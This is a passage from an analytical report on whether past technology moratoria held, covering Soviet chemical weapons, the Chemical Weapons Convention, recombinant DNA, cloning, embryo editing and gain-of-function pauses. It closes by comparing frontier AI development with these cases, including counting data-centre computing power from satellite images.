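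However, Soviet planners seem to have worried more about falling behind than about exploiting a lead. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser on the General Staff, later told American interviewers that chemical weapons were secondary, but that the Soviet Union could not let the United States be superior and so matched everything the Americans had. The 1983 decree on binary weapons fits this account because it was a response to American research, which the halt had never covered. Danilevich had reason to present his side as merely reacting, but Zilinskas's sources repeatedly mention the military's interest in copying American weapons.

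The Soviet biological programme also had reasons to continue that did not depend on the United States. Leitenberg notes that when it began in 1928, no other country had one and neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy. By 1969 it had generals and institutes to defend it. Scientists who worked on it later told interviewers that China was a likely target, so an American decision to give up such weapons would have removed only one of the Soviet reasons for having them.

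Many people in the programme also believed that the Americans were lying. Every former weapons scientist Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings on a supposed secret American programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former germ warfare centre in Maryland that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. The usual theory was that the Pentagon had moved the work to universities and drug companies. This was false, but the Soviet Union was doing much the same thing at Biopreparat.

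American publications added to Soviet suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a lead article on the possibility of weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. Such an article was very unlikely to appear in the Soviet Union without official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet military readers assumed the American article had been approved too.

From 1965, the FBI and the Army used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. According to Leitenberg, messages sent after November 1969 claimed that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

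The operation was certainly foolish, because an American agency was telling Moscow that the president's promise was false. Its effect is much less clear. Soviet Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, although we might not expect papers from fifteen years after the decision to do so. Soviet intelligence also never identified a site where the supposed American work was going on. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's long book on the subject, says the deception "may have reinforced" a belief the Soviets already held.

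The deception could still have mattered in 1970 or 1971. In the late 1960s, some people in the Soviet defence ministry thought biological weapons were useless and wanted to give them up. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have strengthened their case, since the Americans had apparently reached the same conclusion. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, needed a reply, and the obvious one was that the Americans had not really stopped. The false messages would have given him evidence for this if they reached the right people in time, but nobody has shown that they did.

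The Soviet programmes would probably have gone ahead whatever Nixon had done, though perhaps after more argument inside the ministry. Senior intelligence officials may well have known that the American programme was over, but without inspections nobody could prove it to a sceptical general, and some powerful people preferred not to believe it.

### From new weapons to a treaty

American and Soviet officials held talks on chemical disarmament from 1976 to 1980, but the Soviet side refused any verification. President Ronald Reagan then asked Congress to pay for binary weapons. Vice President George Bush twice broke tied Senate votes in favor of the funding in 1983, but the House of Representatives still refused it. Congress approved the money in 1985, with conditions that delayed production until late 1987.

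Part of Reagan's case was that the Soviet Union had an enormous lead. American estimates put its stockpile at around 400,000 tonnes, but Moscow eventually declared about 40,000. Some of the missing weapons may have existed, because Gorbachev reportedly had weapons buried and dumped at sea in 1987 to bring the total closer to the American one. But Zilinskas also describes Soviet efforts in the 1970s to make its forces look stronger than they were, which left American officials very worried about chemical weapons. If so, Soviet deception helped bring back American production, which Soviet diplomats were trying to prevent.

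Bush had presented a draft treaty in Geneva in 1984 that would let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. Many diplomats assumed that Moscow would never accept it. But in August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections at short notice, and American officials began to worry about foreign inspectors entering secret American sites. They later argued for weaker inspections than they had first proposed.

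That October the Soviet army showed foreign visitors its chemical weapons at Shikhany, a test site on the Volga. An official Soviet account, circulated by the Conference on Disarmament (1987), described the purpose as building "an atmosphere of trust". Leitenberg points out that the visitors saw only older weapons.

American factories started making binary shells in December 1987. In September 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data and allow some inspections. On 1 June 1990 Bush, now president, and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and cut each side's stocks to 5,000 tonnes. For the Soviet Union this meant destroying about seven-eighths of the stock it later declared. The United States stopped making binary weapons that year. But neither country ratified the agreement, and Russia later refused to carry it out, saying that the worldwide Chemical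 Weapons Convention would be enough. Negotiators finished the text of that treaty in September 1992, and 130 countries signed it the following January.

Supporters of Reagan's policy think rearming persuaded the Soviet Union to accept inspections. Moscow had refused them for years while the United States was making no chemical weapons, and it accepted them two years after Congress funded new ones. This is what one would expect if the threat of American production had made it less worthwhile for Moscow to keep producing alone. The Soviet concessions also came before the United States made its first binary shell, so the prospect of production may have been enough.

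The first known Soviet response to American binary weapons was to order Soviet ones, which counts against this explanation. Gorbachev was also making similar concessions on nuclear missiles and conventional forces, which suggests a more general cause. He wanted to end an arms race that his country could not afford. Leitenberg thinks that none of the agreements after 1987 would have happened without Gorbachev. Rearmament should have impressed the generals most, but they kept opposing the destruction of their weapons and delayed it until about 2003.

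Other people give more weight to Iraq, which used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 to 1988 and killed thousands of its own Kurdish citizens in Halabja. Iraq was a party to the Geneva Protocol but faced no serious punishment for breaking it. In January 1989, 149 countries met in Paris to condemn the use of chemical weapons and call for a full ban. In May 1991, just after a war in which coalition troops had worn protective suits for fear of Iraqi gas, Bush dropped the long-standing American demands to keep a small stockpile until every dangerous country had joined the ban and to retain a right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

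Iraq's use of chemical weapons explains better than the other two theories why so many countries wanted a treaty and why the final version was stricter than the deal between the superpowers. Gorbachev's change of policy, rather than Iraq, explains why Moscow accepted inspections in 1987. American rearmament may have made it easier for him to argue for that change at home, although this is the hardest of the three claims to test.

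### How the convention treats research

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any poisonous chemical counts, including one that nobody has invented yet, unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and has only the types and amounts that this use requires. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It allows a water company to own tonnes of chlorine but makes chlorine a chemical weapon if an air force puts it in a bomb.

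The rule lets scientists study poisons for medicine, industry or protection against attack, but not develop them as weapons. The difference often lies in what the researchers intend. A laboratory testing gas masks needs some of the same chemicals as one planning an attack. Because inspectors can measure quantities but not intent, the negotiators limited quantities.

The limits are tightest for Schedule 1 chemicals, which are known chemical weapons and their closest precursors and have few ordinary uses. A country may have no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects most of the facilities that make them.

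| Where a country makes Schedule 1 chemicals | Permitted purpose | Yearly limit | Declared to the OPCW and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One main small-scale facility | Research, medicine, drugs or protection | Within the national limit of one tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protection | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved laboratories | Research, medicine or drugs | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medicine or drugs, but not protection | Under 100 g each | No |

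The one-tonne limit is far less than the 40,000 tonnes that Russia declared, so a country that keeps to it cannot prepare for a large chemical war. But the limits offer much less protection against murder, because even the exemption for small laboratories allows more than a poisoner needs.

Members also had to declare any laboratory or test site they had used since 1946 mainly to develop chemical weapons, and must report each year on their protective research. Inspectors regularly visit chemical factories. A country that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site, and the other has no right to refuse. By 2025 no country had asked for one. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing and clear a guilty country, or that the other side would demand one in return.

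The Novichok agents exposed a weakness in the lists that guide routine declarations and inspections. The agents were illegal as weapons under the general-purpose criterion, but they were not on the lists, and Russia did not declare them. Negotiators had agreed on the lists by the end of 1991, before Mirzayanov's disclosures attracted attention abroad, and nobody wanted to reopen them. Even so, Mirzayanov, who had once criticised the convention, came to support it. In a letter to an American senator, released by the Federation of American Scientists, he called it the best way to get at covert programmes.

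### The end of the declared stockpiles

On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin. By then, eight countries had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had reported to the OPCW. Russia had finished destroying its stocks in 2017, at a cost of roughly $10 billion. Leitenberg estimates that foreign governments paid about a fifth of that, including $1.2 billion from the United States. Russia missed the original 2007 deadline by about ten years, and the United States missed it by about sixteen.

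This is an unusual success. Almost every country has joined the convention, although Egypt and North Korea never signed it and Israel has not ratified it. But the success covers only declared weapons, and in 2011 the US government reported that it could not tell whether Russia had declared all its weapons and production sites. Since 2013 there have been several attacks with chemicals that should not have existed or should not have been used as weapons.

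Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus and the United States threatened to bomb the government's forces. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But in April 2017 sarin killed more than eighty people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and joint investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. In 2018 OPCW members voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and the organisation went on to blame Syrian forces for several more attacks with sarin and chlorine. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member.

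President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than a hundred sites might have been involved in the chemical programme, compared with the twenty-six that Assad's government had declared.

In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain told the OPCW that Russia had either carried out the attack or lost control of its materials. Russia denied it and suggested that Britain use the convention's formal procedure for questioning another member. According to Kelle (2022), *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Britain instead asked OPCW experts to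 collect samples, which confirmed the British identification of the chemical. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack.

Salisbury did lead members to update the lists for the first time since the convention came into force. In November 2019 they agreed to add several families of Novichok agents, effective June 2020. Two months after the change took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent of the same general type that was still not on the list. Kelle sees this as a built-in weakness of lists and wants members to reaffirm the general-purpose criterion, which covers such chemicals whatever their structure.

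Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a South American dart frog toxin that is not on the schedules either. They blamed the Russian government, which denied it.

In Ukraine the accusations concern cruder chemicals. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers who smell gas may think it is a deadlier chemical and respond with one. In 2024 the OPCW found a common tear gas in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. Its experts had gone there to identify the chemical and did not say who had used it. The United States accused Russia that year of also using chloropicrin, a choking gas from the First World War. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence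 agencies reported that Russian forces were routinely using such chemicals to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches and shoot them. By then Ukraine had counted about nine thousand attacks and attributed at least three deaths directly to the chemicals. Russia denies using them and accuses Ukraine of doing so. It lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council in November 2023 but remains a member of the convention.

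## What separates restraint that held from restraint that was undercut?

Four of the five halts held, but only the recombinant DNA pause clearly passed all three tests. No single cause explains the difference. Restraint worked best where few people wanted the forbidden result or where waiting for it had few drawbacks, and worst where a government wanted the result and could hide the work. Five cases are too few to prove this pattern, but some narrower comparisons within them are more convincing.

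### Scoring the halts

Most cases include several halts, so the table scores one from each. In the last column, "yes" means no known work elsewhere or in secret defeated the halt's purpose.

| Halt | Held? | Spread? | Escaped undercutting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–1975 | Yes: no known breach before Asilomar | Yes: scientists or funders in Britain, France, Japan and elsewhere also waited | Yes, as far as anyone knows: the NIH found no forbidden experiments in the journals |
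| Limits on cloning babies, since 1997 | Yes: no known breach by anyone who accepted them | Partly: many countries passed bans, but the United Nations could not agree on a treaty, nor the US Congress on a law | Yes, as far as anyone knows: no DNA test has confirmed a clone |
| Limits on births from edited embryos, since 2015 | No: He Jiankui broke Chinese rules | Partly: 75 countries prohibited it by 2020, but 31 had no clear rule or none at all | No: three children were born |
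| US funding pause on gain-of-function research, from 2014 | Yes, though critics dispute the Wuhan grant | No: no other government clearly followed | Unclear: no documented move abroad, but no reliable count either |
| US halt in making lethal chemical weapons, 1969–1987 | Yes: the Army made none until Congress paid for new ones | No: the Soviet Union announced an end to production only in 1987 | No: Soviet chemists secretly developed the Novichok agents |

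The success rate for the five halts ranges from 80% in the first column to 20% if only those that spread fully count, so advocates and critics of moratoria could each cite a figure that supports their view. Two of the five (40%) were not undercut, as far as anyone knows. Counting "partly" as a success would raise the share that spread to 60%, and cloning would then pass all three tests, as recombinant DNA already does.

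The marks also depend on which halt is scored. If the last row covered the Chemical Weapons Convention instead of the American production halt, "spread" would change to yes, because almost every country has joined, and "held" would change to no, because investigators found that Syria used sarin after joining.

A halt can also be judged by whether it achieved what the people who declared it wanted. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, judged twelve moratoria this way, seven in diplomacy and five in science. They think the voluntary halts on cloning helped to calm the public and head off restrictive laws, which suited the biotechnology industry. They count the H5N1 pause of 2012 as a failure, although it lasted a year with no recorded breach. The virologists seemed to think the main problem was unfounded fear, and they hoped to reassure people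 while keeping control of the research. Instead the controversy grew, and in 2014 the government imposed a pause.

Even the best result in the table, the 1974 pause, is open to argument. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorsteinson points out that it did not stop DNA research in the secret Soviet weapons programme. The comment gives no dates, so it does not establish that the Soviet military did any of the forbidden experiments during the seven months of the pause. Even if it did, the pause still served its main purpose of preventing accidents in ordinary laboratories. Herzog and Parson write that all researchers complied, but they rely on Paul Berg, who had called for the pause and was not a neutral judge of it. Russell's study of thirty-two countries is better evidence, and it supports a slightly weaker claim than full compliance.

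### Seven possible causes

The cases suggest seven things that might help restraint to succeed. Each of them fits one case well and another badly.

| What might help | Case that fits best | Case that fits worst |
|---|---|---|
| A small reward for continuing | Cloning: few people wanted a cloned baby | Recombinant DNA: the rewards were huge, and scientists still waited |
| Few people or states able to do the work | Recombinant DNA: one memorandum could reach about a thousand scientists around the world | Chemical weapons: few states mattered, but one of them carried on |
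| Violations that others would see | Chemical weapons: with no inspections, the Novichok programme stayed secret for about twenty years | Cloning: a family could easily hide a clone, but none has come to light |
| A sharp line between allowed and forbidden work | Gain-of-function research: a vague line left officials to decide what the pause covered | Heritable editing: the line was clear, and He Jiankui crossed it |
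| A safer route to the same goal | Recombinant DNA: weakened bacteria and better laboratories | Heritable editing: sperm washing would have protected the twins from their father's HIV |
| A condition for ending the halt | Recombinant DNA: a conference in February 1975 | Cloning: most bans have no end date, and no one is known to have broken them |
| Punishment by the violator's own government | Heritable editing: China imprisoned He Jiankui, and there is no known repeat | Recombinant DNA: the request carried no penalty, and nearly everyone complied |

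Laboratories kept to the recombinant DNA pause even though the technique led to Nobel Prizes and a new industry. The pause postponed those rewards by only a few months, and a laboratory that waited ran little risk of losing a discovery while its competitors were waiting too. What laboratories stood to lose by waiting therefore explains their restraint better than the total value of the research does.

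Whether the people involved want the same thing matters more than how many of them there are. A halt is easier to organise when there are few people to persuade, and thirty-nine virologists were able to agree on a letter. But the Soviet military did not want to give up a weapon just because the American president had stopped making it.

A clear limit helps people respond to a violation more than it helps prevent one. He Jiankui had clearly started a pregnancy with edited embryos, so scientists could condemn him within days. By contrast, the NIH could continue the Wuhan grant because its officials judged that the hybrid viruses fell outside the pause. But a precise limit can soon become outdated. Herzog and Parson found that some cloning laws covered only particular techniques and did not apply to newer ones. A broader law might have stopped valuable research, as American scientists feared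 in 1998.

Review boards can avoid the need for an exact definition. A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested copying the boards that approve medical experiments on people, because their members can use judgement. The commenter added that the members have to know what to look for. The health department's reviewers of gain-of-function research had a more basic problem. They saw only four projects in seven years, because the agency that wanted to fund the work decided what to send them.

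Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, credits the success of the recombinant DNA pause to a two-step strategy of containment. This fits the history, because scientists who stopped in 1974 could expect to do most of the same experiments later, behind better barriers. Embryo testing is a safer alternative to editing embryos. It did not stop He Jiankui, but it probably helps explain why so few others have tried to edit a baby.

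People seem to care about an end condition mainly when they want to resume the work, as Berg's colleagues did. Most doctors who refuse to clone a baby are not waiting for permission. A temporary halt also does not always end on time. In 1974 the US Congress suspended federal funding for research on living embryos and fetuses for four months, pending expert advice. According to Herzog and Parson, the rules that followed in 1975 required an ethics board to review proposals. The board's charter and money ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so funding stopped again by default. Congress turned this into a legal prohibition in 1985 and did not lift it until 1993.

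He Jiankui's announcement raised the question of punishment. Greely (2019), a law professor at Stanford, thought the leaders of science had reacted too weakly and needed to deter violations and expose them. China's prison sentences in December 2019 may well have deterred others, although Russia had turned Denis Rebrikov down before the court ruled. But a government will not punish people for doing what it asked them to do, and the Soviet Union even gave its Novichok developers a prize.

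### Larger collections of cases

Several researchers have tried to look beyond a few famous examples. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken*, on Verfassungsblog, sorts a long list of delayed and abandoned technologies by the apparent reason. Some governments worried about risk or had signed treaties, while others were held back by bureaucratic infighting. In England, inventors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

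Maas identifies several conditions that seem to have helped countries give up a technology unilaterally: a long and uncertain development path with nothing profitable to sell along the way, control by a single institution that can cancel the whole project, and public dislike of the technology. These conditions fit the American biological weapons programme fairly well, since the military controlled it and the president could close it. They fit recombinant DNA badly, because many laboratories could use the technique and almost every experiment produced something worth publishing.

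Many other abandoned projects may have left no public record, as Maas points out. But the essay has no matching list of technologies that people developed despite serious doubts, so it cannot show how often restraint succeeds. It does show that people have sometimes given up technologies that others expected to be important.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, set a stricter standard for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This excludes a country that abandons a weapon because it does not work, or a doctor who does not clone people because no patients want it. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking other people, then choose a promising one to study in detail. This method is designed to find successes,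 and it lacks the same comparison as Maas's list.

By October 2023 they had investigated three cases, according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Its list of plausible cases that they had not investigated included the genetic engineering of humans and chemical weapons. The three they did study were all outside the fields in this comparison:

- **Geoengineering**, meaning deliberate changes to the climate to reduce global warming. The estimated benefit was $1–10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion.
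- **Nuclear power**, which some countries banned or made very expensive through regulation, at an annual cost of up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives.
- **Human challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Earlier trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner.

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) concludes from Jeffrey Heninger's case studies that social norms can block even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators can enforce them. For example, a drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers might have lost its standing in medicine altogether. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something that would have worked.

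Scientists have particular influence while a field is young, but they can use it to support restraint or to weaken it. Korzekwa reports that two years after the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold. Herzog and Parson attribute the change to a 2006 article by the atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen. Either way, a norm that rests on the opinion of a few respected people can weaken quickly when one of them changes sides. The restraint was also incomplete. Herzog and Parson note that a few small experiments went ahead with private or unrestricted money, helped by unclear rules and concealment.

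The biggest weakness in these cases is that the people who could have used the technology might not have gained much from it. Korzekwa acknowledges this. A country that paid to cool the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, and Pfizer would not necessarily have sold more vaccine by finishing a month earlier, so the incentive might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. A reader on LessWrong also objected to the claim about vaccine trials, saying it made the other points harder to appreciate. Another reader, replying to a later essay, *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, questioned the nuclear case, arguing that regulating AI would win less support from policymakers than nuclear regulation because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later.

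### Does progress jump when a halt ends?

A temporary halt might do less good than it seems if people make up the lost progress as soon as it ends. In AI, the usual worry is that chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could train much more powerful models immediately afterwards. Researchers call this stored potential an overhang.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Heninger looked for past cases in which a technology progressed steadily, paused and then grew rapidly back to its old trend. He examined several hundred graphs from two databases, one with 135 entries, mostly on the cost and production of a technology, and the other with 21 case studies of technological progress. A case counted only if something outside the technology, such as war or regulation, caused the pause and better inputs drove the recovery. He also considered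 technologies that governments had banned and later made fully legal again.

The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947 because of the Second World War, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, which the war had helped to develop. Records rose very quickly for two years, but they never quite reached the old trend and then stalled again. Fibre-optic cables showed a clearer jump, but Heninger excluded them because the pause came from a difficult engineering problem. American Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, has no comparable production cost figures from before and after. People drank less afterwards than before, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in cost.

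Heninger suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and students go elsewhere while it lasts, and the banned industry's suppliers lose a customer, so its inputs may improve more slowly. Heninger cites recombinant DNA as an example because detailed safety rules replaced the pause. However, he describes the pause as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments, when it was a request to defer two types. It was also far too short to show up clearly in yearly data.

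The search is useful evidence against assuming that a jump must happen, but it is weaker than "several hundred graphs" suggests. Most of those technologies never had a pause imposed from outside, so there were probably few real tests of whether a technology recovers from one. Warships are a possible counterexample, because the naval powers limited battleships by treaty in the 1920s and 1930s and the United States then built ships very quickly. But it was fighting a world war by then, and would have built many ships even without the earlier limit.

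A reader on the AI Impacts blog made a stronger objection. Many technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, so no backlog of possible progress builds up when that research stops. AI may depend more on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger answers this kind of argument by saying that AI is a major market for advanced chips, so a pause would slow their improvement too, but the history of racing cars can't settle the disagreement.

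The five cases point to a more modest version of the same concern. When the United States resumed producing chemical weapons in 1987, it made a binary design that the Army had developed during the halt. If someone again started pregnancies with edited embryos, they would likewise have better methods than He Jiankui had, even if progress did not speed up afterwards.

### What five cases cannot prove

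With seven possible causes and five cases, one of the causes could easily match the results by chance. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each cause was present in each case. A particular cause would match the result in at least four of the five cases with probability 6/32, or about 19%, and at least one of the seven would do so with probability 1 − (26/32)⁷, or about 77%. Real causes tend to occur together, which changes the exact figure, but a good match for one of them is still weak evidence.

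In each case several conditions occurred together, which makes their separate effects hard to identify. Recombinant DNA research was a small field with a public record of results, safer methods and a planned end to its pause, and nobody can tell from this one success which of these the pause could have succeeded without. Cloning combined low demand with great danger and a low chance of success. The Soviet chemical programme had military value, secrecy and government protection.

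Unknown violations affect some marks much more than others. Imagine that we initially put the chance of a violation at 30%, and then hear of none. If a violation would come to light 90% of the time, our estimate should fall to about 4%:

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

If a breach would come to light only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. These numbers are invented, but a breach by a biologist seeking credit for a discovery in 1974 was probably more likely to come to light than a cloned child hidden by a family. The lack of known clones is therefore weaker evidence that restraint held than the lack of known breaches of the recombinant DNA pause.

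Violations can also take years to come to light. Almost eighteen years passed between the Soviet decision to expand the biological weapons programme and the first defector's account of it, so anyone assessing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 would have had only suspicions of Soviet cheating. By that standard, it is early to judge the gain-of-function pause, which began twelve years ago, or the restraint on edited babies since 2018.

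Low demand or an ordinary lack of progress can look like restraint. Heninger found in *Examples of progress for a particular technology stopping* that stagnation is not unusual and that regulation is only one of its causes. Cloning is the clearest example here, because nearly all attempts failed in the laboratory until 2013. Removing cloning from the table because it never really tested anyone's restraint would leave recombinant DNA as the only halt listed as not undercut.

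The choice of cases is another limitation. All five are well known because people argued about them, and four come from biology. Herzog and Parson's five scientific cases also all involved biomedical research or its applications, which they attributed to the greater controversy in that field. Technologies that nobody tried to stop are missing, as are halts so uneventful that historians ignored them.

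More cases would help, but only up to a point. Greely's *On Asilomars* (2015) remarked that a few more Asilomar-style conferences might reveal the method's strengths and weaknesses. But even with a rich history, people can pick the parts that suit them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to think about AI, and found that writers had moved from one part of that history to another within a few years. It suggests that AI was changing too fast for them to draw stable lessons.

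### Comparisons that survive

The more reliable comparisons are between cases that share the same technology, people or country but differ in some other way. They support narrower conclusions than a ranking of the seven causes would.

Cloning offers the best comparison. Britain, China and Japan were ready to outlaw cloning babies but not cloning for research. The technique, countries and period were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that only research cloning promised medical benefits. Danger may also explain part of it, since only reproductive cloning put a child at risk. The comparison holds even if someone has secretly cloned a baby, because it concerns what governments said they would accept.

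The Dutch biologists observed the 1974 pause but later took their experiments abroad. The scientists and the technique were much the same, but the gap between national rules had widened. In American stem-cell research, Vakili and colleagues similarly concluded that the main effect of the 2001 limits was to move work to states and countries with more favourable rules and funding. Together these cases are fairly good evidence that a country loses work abroad when its rules are noticeably stricter, its researchers can travel and other countries welcome what they do. They do not show how large the gap in rules has to be.

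Comparing He Jiankui with Rebrikov cannot show whether timing or government mattered, because the two cases differed in both. Rebrikov came forward after the scandal over He Jiankui had shocked the world, and he lived under a different government.

The two weapons treaties are a better test of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had none, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. The Chemical Weapons Convention required inspections, and Russia destroyed the 40,000 tonnes it had declared. Inspections weren't the only difference, since the Soviet Union had collapsed by then and foreign money paid for part of the work. Still, without inspectors, other countries would have had only Russia's word that it had destroyed the weapons. They still have only its word about the Novichok agents, which it never declared.

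## How closely does frontier AI development resemble these cases?

Frontier AI most resembles chemical weapons. Governments want it for their armed forces, a few countries lead, and some of the work needs large industrial sites while the rest consists of ideas that one person can take elsewhere. But private companies develop AI and sell it to the public. The strength of the comparison also depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. Figures from December 2026 suggest it may need less than people assumed when they designed limits.

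### The rewards for carrying on

Restraint was easiest where few people wanted the result, but demand for AI is strong. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

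Pausing would also cost more than it did in 1974. An AI company that stopped for seven months, the length of the recombinant DNA pause, would still have to pay for its chips as they became outdated.

AI also has military value. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that some authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes that speech alongside OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI had a commercial interest in giving this warning, but governments seem to believe it. Nixon could give up biological weapons partly because his commanders doubted the weapons would work, and few commanders have such doubts about AI.

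But several of the people building frontier AI say that it could kill them too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) collects their remarks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. His explanation sounds like that of a player in an assurance game, who would stop if the others did, though it is also convenient for someone who wants to continue anyway.

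### How many would have to agree

Few organisations can advance frontier AI. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. Hardware ownership is almost as concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research. That is a small profession, though larger than the thousand or so scientists who received Roy Curtiss's memorandum in 1974.

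Many more organisations can follow the leading AI developers. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the leading closed models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them, and a halt could not recall copies already downloaded. The H5N1 pause had a similar limit, because journals published the two papers that had started the dispute while the pause was in effect.

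Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### What a satellite can count

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. The data centre's cooling equipment is usually on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it.

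*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn this way. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical buildings. One zone had hardly any cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye ruled it out. In the other two they found four finished buildings with dense cooling. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they worked out that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Water vapour above a tower and blurred fan blades suggested that some of the equipment was running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

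The result was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit of computing power), with an uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI sites in China, but has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is roughly as powerful as the world's largest site was in August 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about elevenfold during two years of treaty negotiations.

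The gap in chip production is even wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

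American export controls help maintain the gap, so loosening them could narrow it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Counting data centres from outside also has limits. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. Its own building-by-building count puts capacity at more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. Those figures cover data centres of every kind, so they don't contradict the much larger gap in AI chips, but an inspector might have to rule out many of those buildings. A photograph of a cooling tower doesn't show what the computers are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much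 Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers.

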